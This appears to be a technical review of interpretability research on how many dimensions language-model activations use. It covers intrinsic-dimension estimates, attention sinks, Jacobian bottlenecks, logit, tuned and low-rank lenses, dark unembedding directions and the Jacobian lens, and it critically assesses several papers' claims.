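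Other measurements show the same general pattern. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) used 100-word sequences from Wikipedia and again found that the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, so the estimate did not grow with width.

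Low intrinsic dimension is compatible with high effective rank, as the loop in the previous section showed. Researchers also disagree about whether these estimates measure intrinsic dimension at all. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give three reasons to doubt that they do.

Nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension when its true value is high, and this bias grows sharply with the dimension. Researchers therefore often treat the estimate as a lower bound and compare only how it rises and falls between layers.

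Schulte and Rügamer argue that even this comparison fails. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, which means it can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can reduce the dimension of its input, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but cannot increase it. The intrinsic dimension can therefore never increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates do increase in early layers.

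This argument doesn't cover measurements of the last token alone. The theorem applies to the activations at all positions together, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Suppose 10,000 different texts all end in "the". In Llama, their last tokens all start from the same vector, a single point with dimension zero. After a few layers of attention, their activations differ because the earlier tokens differ. The dimension at the last position can therefore rise without contradicting the theorem.

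Their remaining argument does not have this problem. A model has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length can produce only a finite number of activations. Any finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of zero. An estimate of 10 or 20 must therefore describe how the points are spaced at the distances found in the sample.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to nearer and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1.0 and 1.2 to 5.0 and 5.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If these ratios were typical, the estimated dimension would rise from about 5 to about 25. The activations' norms also grew, but this alone cannot explain the pattern, because multiplying every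 distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

The entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum rose and fell in almost the same pattern as the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that both reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. The evidence is only that the two curves look similar, but their explanation fits the results on shuffled text and training, which show that the peak is real. If they are right, the rise and fall across layers is informative, but the value of 10 is not a count of the dimensions in use.

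### When one token dominates

Some analyses find that a single direction holds more than 90% of the variance in the activations of a model's middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces this to one token, a special marker that many models put at the start of every text. In the middle layers, the marker's activation can become 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as in earlier layers.

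They computed the spectrum separately for each prompt, using a matrix of activations with one row per token. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's activation, and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. They proved that the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other activations align with the first. So if M is much larger than R, one direction must dominate, even if α is 0.

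For example, a prompt might have 100 tokens, where the first token's activation has a norm of 100 and the other 99 have a norm of 1. If the activations are all at right angles to one another, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared norm. The effective rank computed from squared singular values is 1.1 with the first token and 99 without it. Subtracting the mean activation would barely help, because the mean contains only a hundredth of the outlier.

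Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP update from the first token. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the team's entropy measure stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

This explains why Wang and colleagues could find an effective rank of 88% in a closely related model. In a document of 1,024 tokens, a first token with 1,000 times the usual norm would lie about 32 standard deviations from the mean, far beyond their cut-off of five. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), this token's activation also becomes highly consistent across inputs, so the direction that dominates the spectrum carries little information about the text. But that direction still has a function. Many attention heads attend mostly to the first token, and completely removing this effect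 made the models perform worse.

### Single texts

A single text covers only part of what a model can represent, and estimates for single texts vary as much as those for large samples. Pedashenko and colleagues used local estimators and found that most well-formed texts fall between 5 and 15 dimensions. The forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) instead estimated how many linear directions the model needs to reproduce a text.

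The experiment pooled the activations from all layers for a short passage about the meaning of life. It then restricted every layer's update to the n strongest directions and found the smallest n at which the model gave the passage its original probability. This was 1,886 of 4,096 dimensions. But the passage has only about 70 tokens, so 32 layers supply roughly 2,300 vectors, which can span at most that many dimensions. A longer text might have given a higher number.

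tailcalled also compared the subspaces of four texts and found that they overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same size. Two random subspaces with 1,886 dimensions each would have an overlap equivalent to about 868 shared dimensions. In a larger run with 1,291 texts that the model generated, even the least-used direction appeared in about half of the subspaces. This suggests that Llama 3 8B does not reserve separate dimensions for separate topics. The evidence is weak, though, because pooling the layers could hide structure within each one, and most of the generated texts were mathematics problems. The post itself calls the experiment "kind of a null result".

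### How small changes travel through the layers

These measurements describe where activations lie. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measures how a model responds to small changes in its activations, which can be a much narrower property.

The basic tool is the Jacobian of a layer, a table with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that output coordinate changes with that input coordinate. Multiplying the Jacobians from one layer through the last gives the effect of a small change in that layer's input on the final residual stream. The singular values of this product measure how much those layers together amplify or shrink small changes along different input directions.

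Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaged them for each layer and multiplied the averages. They calculated effective rank from the squared singular values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 for the product of all 42 layers.

Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining. Fernando and Guitchounts also separated each Jacobian's eigenvalues from its coupling, the part that feeds one direction into another. Removing the coupling from every layer of Llama while keeping the eigenvalues raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and replacing the coupling with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216. The narrowing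 therefore depends on the trained model's particular structure, not just on the size of its Jacobians.

The exact values are less certain than the trend. To save computation, the calculations for Llama and for OLMo's full products kept only the 512 largest singular values, so none of those effective ranks could exceed 512. The figures of 436 and 326 are therefore probably too low. By comparison, a full calculation for the last layer of untrained OLMo gave about 4,006. A separate calculation in the same paper gives 55.5 for the trained OLMo product instead of 42.

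### Does the bottleneck limit the number of features?

Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements show that small changes at the first layer affect the final activation mostly along a few directions. This does not support their conclusion that the bottleneck "bounds from above how many independent features any single forward pass can propagate" from the input to the output.

Effective rank measures how evenly strength is distributed across directions, and it has no cut-off below which a direction counts as lost. Suppose each of 32 layers stretches seven directions by 20% and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged. After the last layer, the seven directions are 342 times as strong as the rest, and the effective rank from squared singular values is about 7.5. Yet the other 4,089 directions keep their original strength, and a readout could recover all of them. Wang and colleagues used unsquared singular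 values, which would give the same matrix an effective rank of about 750. The singular values of the real products span several orders of magnitude, so some directions may fade almost completely, but the effective rank does not show how many.

A Jacobian also describes only very small changes around one activation. Replacing one word with another moves the activation much further, and the model may then respond in ways the Jacobian does not predict. Effects that differ between inputs can also cancel out when averaged. The claim is about a single forward pass, and the product of 32 averages does not describe one.

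Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each layer on one token in isolation, so their Jacobians leave out all the information that attention moves between tokens, which is much of the normal computation. The Jacobian lens also relies on averaged Jacobians, but it includes effects on later outputs. The full product also covers only changes that enter at the first layer. Later layers add information from the context and from their own weights, so the final residual stream can vary in thousands of dimensions even if small changes at the start affect only a few.

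Even if activations were strictly limited to seven dimensions, they could represent more than seven features. The toy network described earlier used superposition to store five features in two dimensions, provided few were active at once.

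## How wide are the subspaces that logit and tuned lenses read?

Logit and tuned lenses can respond to nearly every direction in the residual stream, but far more strongly to some than to others. Researchers have trained tuned lenses whose learned correction has a rank of only 3% to 8% of the model's width, and these approximate the model's output nearly as well as unrestricted lenses. These low-rank lenses still read much more than 3% to 8% of the directions, because the original activation also passes through them.

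### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A model's final residual-stream vector is the activation h at some layer plus every update that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those updates and treats h as the final vector:

1. It applies the model's final normalisation, which removes differences in the vector's overall length.
2. It multiplies the result by the unembedding, which gives a score for every token.
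3. It applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities.

The logit lens can give poor results when early layers don't match the unembedding, as described earlier, or when the updates from the later layers it skips are large on average. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top guess was often just the input token.

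The tuned lens corrects the activation before applying the same three steps. It replaces h with

(I + A)h + b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, A is a learned d × d matrix, and b is a learned vector. The vector b can stand in for the average of the missing updates, while A can move information from the directions used at that layer to those used at the end. Each layer has its own A and b. Both start at zero, so training begins with the logit lens.

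Training adjusts A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities P and the lens's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over all tokens.

The divergence is zero when the lens's prediction matches the model's. If the model gives "great" 80% and "terrible" 20% but the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. The target is the model's own output, so researchers don't need labelled data. But the training objective only rewards recovering information that helps predict that output.

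The correction greatly reduces the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities diverged from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the same study diverged from each other by 0.0068 bits.

### What the unembedding lets through

The unembedding matrix of the largest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns. Its rank cannot exceed 1,600, so the 50,257 scores always lie in a space of at most 1,600 dimensions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) argued that this limit could prevent a model from matching real language. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, where d is the number of columns in the unembedding matrix, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

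*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that this limit, which caps the rank of the scores at d and that of the log-probabilities at d + 1, does not restrict which token can have the highest probability. In theory, the limit therefore does not affect a model that always picks its top token.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested the 2017 hypothesis on real text. It fitted scores of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, as closely as possible to observed next-token frequencies. These scores matched the frequencies much more closely than the predictions of even the largest fully trained models did, so the rank limit does not explain the models' larger errors. It is unclear whether this would hold for a larger sample of contexts.

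The width of the subspace a lens reads depends on which changes in the activation affect the scores. If the unembedding has full rank, every direction affects some scores, and one could recover the normalised vector from the complete list of scores. But a person usually looks at only the top few tokens, and some directions barely affect them.

Each singular value of the unembedding measures how much a step of length 1 along its singular direction changes the vector of token scores. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found that the largest singular value was 1.9 times the second largest in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen, the largest value was 135 and the next 19 ranged from 23 down to 14. Part of the largest value may come from an offset that all tokens share, which shifts every score equally and so has no effect on the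 probabilities.

### Low rank beyond the next token

The rank limit applies to one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar structure in longer outputs. They took up to 10,000 opening passages, followed each with many continuations, and recorded the model's scores for the next token after each combination. Each row of the resulting matrix contains the scores for one opening across all the continuations.

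Low-rank matrices approximated this matrix well in a wide range of models, although the architecture does not force it to have a low rank. This low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pretraining. Combining a model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts could even generate a continuation of a different prompt.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank d if no such matrix, for any choice of openings and continuations, has a rank above d. Real models fit this definition only approximately. In OLMo-7b, the k-th singular value fell roughly as k^(−0.536). If that trend continued to the 10,000th value, the first 500 would account for about three quarters of the sum of squares, so the matrix has no clear rank cutoff. These results describe outputs, and activations can vary in many more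 ways than can be seen in the outputs.

### Directions the logit lens barely sees

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding of LLaMa2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, these "dark" directions span 256 of 5,120 dimensions. Removing them made the model's predictions much worse.

Most of the damage came from the first token. An early layer writes a large vector at that position, almost entirely in the dark directions, so the token's activation can be enormous, as the previous section described. Attention heads that have no useful information to move can then attend to the first token without disturbing the next-token scores. When Cancedda swapped dark components between different texts but left the first token intact, the sharp loss of accuracy disappeared. When he preserved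 the dark directions, removing another 25% of the dimensions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. He concluded that the dark directions mainly support this use of the first token.

More recently, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*) found another function for the dark components. They also left the first token unchanged and scrambled the dark components of the others, this time in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the dark directions span 205 of 4,096 dimensions. As a control, they scrambled enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to damage predictions on Wikipedia text by the same amount.

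One test used passages that contradict well-known facts, and measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the alternative. In Qwen, scrambling the dark components in layers 20–23 reduced this rate from 88% to 22%, while the control reduced it to 81%. On factual questions without a passage, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Preference for the passage's answer fell less in Llama, from 83% to 65%. Scrambling the dark components in early or middle layers also nearly eliminated Qwen's ability to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens.

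These findings are compatible with Cancedda's results. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that scrambling the dark components had little effect on ordinary text in most layers. Average loss on ordinary text can therefore miss a function that matters greatly for particular tasks.

The dark directions can also help detect errors. Kuleshova and colleagues used the share of an activation's length that lies in these directions to estimate how much a model relies on its source text. They combined this estimate with an existing measure of reliance on stored knowledge to flag unsupported answers. On a question-answering dataset, the combination scored 5 to 8 points higher than a detector that estimated reliance on the source from attention patterns.

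A tuned lens could in principle recover such information, because A can move it into directions to which the unembedding gives large weight. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines the related case of function vectors, which can steer a model towards a task even when the logit lens cannot decode the answer. It also tests a tuned lens whose correction can only rescale and shift individual coordinates. A full tuned lens can also mix coordinates, so it might recover more.

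### Low-rank corrections

For a model of width 4,096, A contains about 16.8 million numbers per layer. A low-rank lens replaces A with the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, which contain 2dr numbers in total. The correction then depends on at most r directions in the activation.

Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) tested this design, called LoRA-Lens, on OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*. They tried ranks from 1/64 to 1/4 of the model's width and chose 1/32, or about 3%. For a width of 4,096, this gives a rank of 128 and about 94% fewer parameters than a full-rank matrix.

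With 3–6% of the width, LoRA-Lens comes close to a full-rank lens. A later paper from the same group cites this work as showing that it matches one, which is too strong. The KL divergence of LoRA-Lens differed from that of the tuned lens by an average of 0.12 to 0.15 per layer, depending on the model family. In the example with "great" and "terrible", a lens that gave 50% to each had a divergence of 0.19, so the gap is small but not negligible. On instruction-tuned models, the two lenses differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in how often their top prediction agreed with the model's.

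Trimigno and colleagues chose a low-rank design because they had found the corrections in ordinary tuned lenses were already low-rank. In OLMo models, they report an effective rank below 3% of the width but a participation ratio near half the width. The participation ratio can't exceed the effective rank if both are computed from the same version of the spectrum, so they may have mixed squared and unsquared singular values. For example, if one of 4,096 directions holds half of the squared total and the others share the rest equally, the effective rank from squared values is 3% of the width and the participation ratio from unsquared values is 52%.

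*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 Small. The best rank-64 approximation of an unrestricted correction kept only 59% of the correction's squared size, and using this approximation in the final layer raised the KL divergence by 54%. But a correction trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the unrestricted lens. Low-rank training therefore found a different solution, which is possible because the two corrections only need to give similar output probabilities on activations the model produces.

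The table shows how performance depended on the rank. The figures are averages over GPT-2 Small's 12 layers after 1,000 training steps.

| Rank of correction | Share of width | KL divergence from model | Same top token as unrestricted lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
| 32 | 4% | 0.696 | 65.5% |
| 64 | 8% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| 128 | 17% | 0.574 | 74.6% |
| 384 | 50% | 0.539 | 79.3% |
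| Unrestricted | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |

Raising the rank above 64 reduces the average divergence only slightly. At rank 384, the average divergence is as low as the unrestricted lens's, but the two lenses still give different top tokens about a fifth of the time. Early layers are the hardest to approximate. At rank 64, the agreement was 57% in the first layer and 89% in the last.

Pettyjohn and colleagues' OmniLens reads attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. They trained 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, six for each of its 80 layers plus two more. The model has a width of 8,192 and each lens has a rank of 64, so a lens has 98.4% fewer parameters than a full-rank one. The full set has about six times as many lenses as a standard tuned-lens setup but uses 90.5% fewer parameters.

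The rank is only 0.8% of the 70B model's width, but how much this reduces accuracy is unclear because no unrestricted lens was available for comparison. OmniLens still detected malicious instructions in prompts almost perfectly on five tasks where earlier tuned lenses had done the same. On a set of easy science questions, its detection score was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the logit lens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

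### The correction's rank is not the lens's rank

A low-rank lens computes h + Ah + b. The low rank limits only the correction Ah, because h also reaches the unembedding directly. If the model's width is 4,096 and A has rank 128, A maps a 3,968-dimensional subspace to zero. The matrix I + A leaves activations in that subspace unchanged, so its rank is at least 3,968.

The rank of A measures how many directions the lens corrects rather than how many it reads. If A is zero, its rank is zero, but the lens is then the logit lens and can respond to every direction that the unembedding can. For a lens to read only one direction, A would have to cancel the identity in the other 4,095, so its rank would have to be at least 4,095.

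A more direct way to measure a lens's width is to remove directions from the activation and see how the lens's output changes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduced a method for this called causal basis extraction. It searches for the direction whose removal changes the output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. It removes a direction by setting the activation's component along that direction to its average.

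The same directions were then removed from the activations of Pythia 410M at layer 18. Those that strongly affected the lens also tended to affect the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. However, removing any direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, including some directions that had almost no effect on the lens. The method ranks directions by influence but does not give a single width, because researchers still have to decide how small an effect counts as none.

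### The predictive readout subspace

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used the correction to study how predictions develop across a model's layers. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they found the k activation directions to which A responds most strongly and called the space spanned by these directions the predictive readout subspace. They compared neighbouring layers by averaging the cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces.

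In all eight models, the similarity rose in the early layers, stayed fairly steady, and fell near the end. Lombardo and colleagues divided this curve into three phases:

- In the first 20% of the layers, the similarity rises, and the effective rank of the activations grows. The tuned lens's top guess already matches the model's final choice about 30% of the time at layer 1, while the logit lens manages only about 1% in this phase.
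- In the next 59%, the subspace changes little between layers. The tuned lens's success rate rises to about 56%, but the logit lens reaches only 3–10%.
- In the last 21%, the subspace shifts towards the directions that the unembedding reads. The logit lens's success rate rises to 30–50%.

These shares are averages, and the middle phase's share has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. In deeper models, most of the additional layers are in the middle phase, while the number of layers in the other two grows slowly or hardly at all.

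The tuned lens's success at early layers shows that activations can contain useful information about the next token many layers before the logit lens can read it. But some of that success may come from the lens itself. At layer 1, the activation still largely reflects the current token, so a trained lens could learn which tokens usually follow it even if the model has done little to predict the next one.

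The number of phases is also partly built into the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the curve and so always finds three phases. The boundaries changed little when k varied from 1% to 50% of the width, which suggests the overall rise and fall is real. The descriptions of what each phase does are less certain because Lombardo and colleagues did not test them by intervening in the models.

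Lombardo and colleagues chose k, so their study does not measure how wide the subspace is. The subspace may also miss some of the predictive information. If some of that information already lies along directions that the unembedding reads well, A does not have to correct it, so those directions may not be among A's strongest. The shortened lens, which uses only the top k directions of A, still passes on the whole activation. Its working well therefore does not show that projecting the activation onto those directions captures the prediction, although Lombardo and colleagues suggest that it does. They note that a compressible prediction would not make the activation itself low-rank.

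### Information the next token does not need

Even if a few dozen directions were enough to predict the next token, the activation could hold much other information, some of which might affect later tokens. In the vision-language experiments described earlier, for example, Fedzechkina and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about images and used tuned lenses to record the scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. Probes on these scores recovered much of the information in the residual stream, including properties the question had not mentioned.

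They also compared these scores with an equal number of the model's highest final scores. Both sets revealed similar amounts about the object in the question, but the final scores generally revealed less about background objects.

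## How much does the Jacobian lens read at once?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every token in the vocabulary, and its vectors can span nearly the whole residual stream. But at any one position and layer, only about 25 of these vectors are active beyond what random directions would give. They explain at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than random directions do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported these figures in the July 2026 paper that introduced the lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their measurements come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

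### From many Jacobians to one lens

Unlike the logit and tuned lenses, the J-lens estimates how an activation affects everything the model might write from that point on. It works as follows:

1. Take the activation h at one layer and position, and compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to h, which is a d × d matrix.
2. Do the same for the final residual stream at every later position, which h can influence through attention.
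3. Average these matrices over all positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles pretraining data. The result is one matrix, J, for the layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J and then apply the same final steps as the logit lens.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where U is the unembedding. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the role that the word plays in one context.

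Each token's row in the product UJ is its J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector and the activation.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors without changing the components orthogonal to both. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time.

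The J-lens predicts the next token poorly. Through most of the network, its predictions were further from the model's output than the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted best, but its predictions of the output displaced the intermediate steps. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the learned vector b, which is the same for every input. This supports the earlier suspicion that some of the tuned lens's success in those layers comes from the lens itself.

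### Why J-space is not a subspace

A ranked list of tokens does not show how many concepts are active, because related words have overlapping vectors. An activation that contains "spider" will probably also give high scores to "Spider" and "spiders". To get a less repetitive list, Gurnee and colleagues look for a few J-lens vectors that together approximate the activation. They use a greedy method called gradient pursuit, which works roughly like this:

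1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Choose the J-lens vector that best matches the remainder.
3. Adjust the strengths of all the vectors chosen so far to reduce the error, without letting any strength fall below zero.
4. Subtract the combination from the activation to get a new remainder, and repeat until there are K vectors.

Once "spider" is on the list, the remainder contains little that "spiders" could explain, so the next vector usually adds something different.

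J-space is the set of all points that such a combination of k vectors can produce, where k is usually no more than 25. Suppose there are only three J-lens vectors, 120 degrees apart in a plane, and k is 1. J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The vectors span the plane, but most points in it lie on none of the rays. Unlike a linear subspace, this J-space does not contain the sum of two points from different rays, or the point you get by reversing the direction of one of its points.

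Each choice of k vectors gives a cone with k dimensions, and J-space is the union of all these cones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ cones. J-space has no single width because each cone has 25 dimensions, but together the cones can extend in every direction of the residual stream.

Principal angles cannot compare two sets of this shape. The paper suggests comparing them by how well each approximates the model's activations, which works even if the sets share no vectors. Its formula doesn't quite match its text, because the formula uses the full span of each group of k vectors and so allows negative strengths.

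### How the span changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions captures most of the variance across the J-lens vectors. The fraction then rises sharply, and the vectors spread over most of the stream. The fraction rises again after about layer 92, where J approaches the identity and the J-lens vectors approach the rows of the unembedding. Even the early vectors could span the whole stream, because a direction counts towards the span however little the vectors vary along it.

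A formula from Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, helps to explain the early narrowness. The matrix J has singular values σᵢ, each with an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. If w is a token's row in the unembedding, its J-lens vector is

Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ.

Every token's vector is therefore a mixture of the same input directions, and the directions with the largest singular values get the most weight. Suppose J has two singular values, 10 and 1, and two tokens have unembedding rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the output directions. These rows are at right angles, but the tokens' J-lens vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart.

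The narrowing in early layers also fits Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that a product of Jacobians has a lower effective rank the more layers it covers, although their calculation left out attention between tokens.

The average of several matrices may also have a much higher or lower rank than the matrices themselves. For example, a matrix that passes on only the first coordinate and one that passes on only the second each have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. Averaging lowers the rank from 2 to 1 if one matrix passes on both coordinates unchanged and the other flips the sign of the second. Ostrow and colleagues found clear differences between the average and individual spectra in four open models. The span of the J-lens vectors therefore does not show how many directions affect the output in a particular context.

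### Counting the active vectors

Occupancy measures how many J-lens vectors are active at one position and layer. Gurnee and colleagues ran the sparse fit twice, once with the J-lens vectors and once with an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of vectors at which adding another J-lens vector improves the fit less than adding another random direction does.

The random control is necessary because a large set of directions always contains some that match an activation by chance. By a rough calculation, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would explain about 9% of the variance of any activation in a 4,096-dimensional space.

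Median occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at around 25, although it varied between contexts. The team also measured how much variance the J-lens vectors explained when the number of vectors matched each layer's median occupancy. In the five middle layers tested, the J-lens vectors never explained more than the random directions did by over 10% of the total variance.

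Occupancy may be near zero in early layers because the lens fails there, not because there is nothing to read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and offer some independent evidence that the model changes around layer 38. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, but it shows only that the model settles on an interpretation at that depth. Earlier layers might still contain words that the lens cannot read.

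The team also used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much lies outside J-space. They ran each of the autoencoder's feature directions through the J-lens and checked whether the scores peaked sharply on a few tokens. After they excluded features that mainly produce the next token, the share that passed this test reached at most about 15% of the dictionary. The features that failed were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for section headings and one for the counter in a programming loop.

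### Lists of words

Several J-lens vectors may represent one concept, so an occupancy of 25 may correspond to fewer than 25 concepts. To count separate concepts, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a listed word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer between 38 and 92.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew, because earlier words dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

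When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present in the J-lens readout after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Even one word could bring up many related ones. After the model read "shark", the readout included "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The model is therefore probably representing the category, which the lens displays as many separate words, rather than remembering 80 items.

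The counting rule also affects these numbers. A list of 25 tokens can show at most 25 words, so a count near 80 requires pooling several layers. The study sampled 14 layers in this range, so up to 350 different tokens could have counted as present at one comma. The same pattern appeared at a single layer, but with lower counts.

The different capacity figures would be consistent if each unrelated word activated about a dozen related vectors, since one or two words would then account for an occupancy of 25. This is only a guess, because the two measurements used different texts and criteria.

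New categories quickly displaced old ones in the readout. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next switch. Words within a block stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of topic, rather than the passage of time, seems to remove them.

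Capacity also depends on what the model is doing. In another experiment, the model was told to think about two things while copying a sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they often appeared at the same token. If one was among the top ten words, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that combined separate prompts. When the model had to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem, the overlap was 9%, compared with 29% in the control.

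### How much the small part matters

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on what the model says. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They used 16 J-lens vectors to split each concept vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance.

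In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They replaced the vector for its choice with the vector for an item outside its ten most likely answers. The swap counted as a success if the new item entered the top five. They ran this test with the J-lens vectors alone, with the J-space parts, and with the remainders.

They also tested two-step questions in which the model had to work out an unstated concept, such as China, to reach the answer. They estimated that concept's vector from other prompts that implied it, and used 25 J-lens vectors for the split. Here, a swap counted as successful only if the matching answer came first.

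| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers prevented later layers from writing the new concept into J-space, the remainder had almost no effect (last row). This suggests that most of the remainder's influence passes through J-space too.

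The naming test gives the J-space part an advantage because it scales every change to the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and scaling strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% figure shows that J-space directions are very effective for their length, not that they cause most of the effect at their natural size.

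The result also follows partly from the method, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that tend to make the model say particular words. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, since the model uses the concept to answer them without saying it. But the remainder succeeded in 28% of those trials when the researchers did not hold the J-lens coordinates fixed, so the separation is less clean than the naming test suggests.

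### What averaging keeps

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaged Jacobian as a form of regression. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the matrix in the linear formula that best predicts the average of the model's present and future final vectors from h.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose the output is h³, so its slope at h is 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and the best-fit line also has a slope of 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two data points has a slope of 1.

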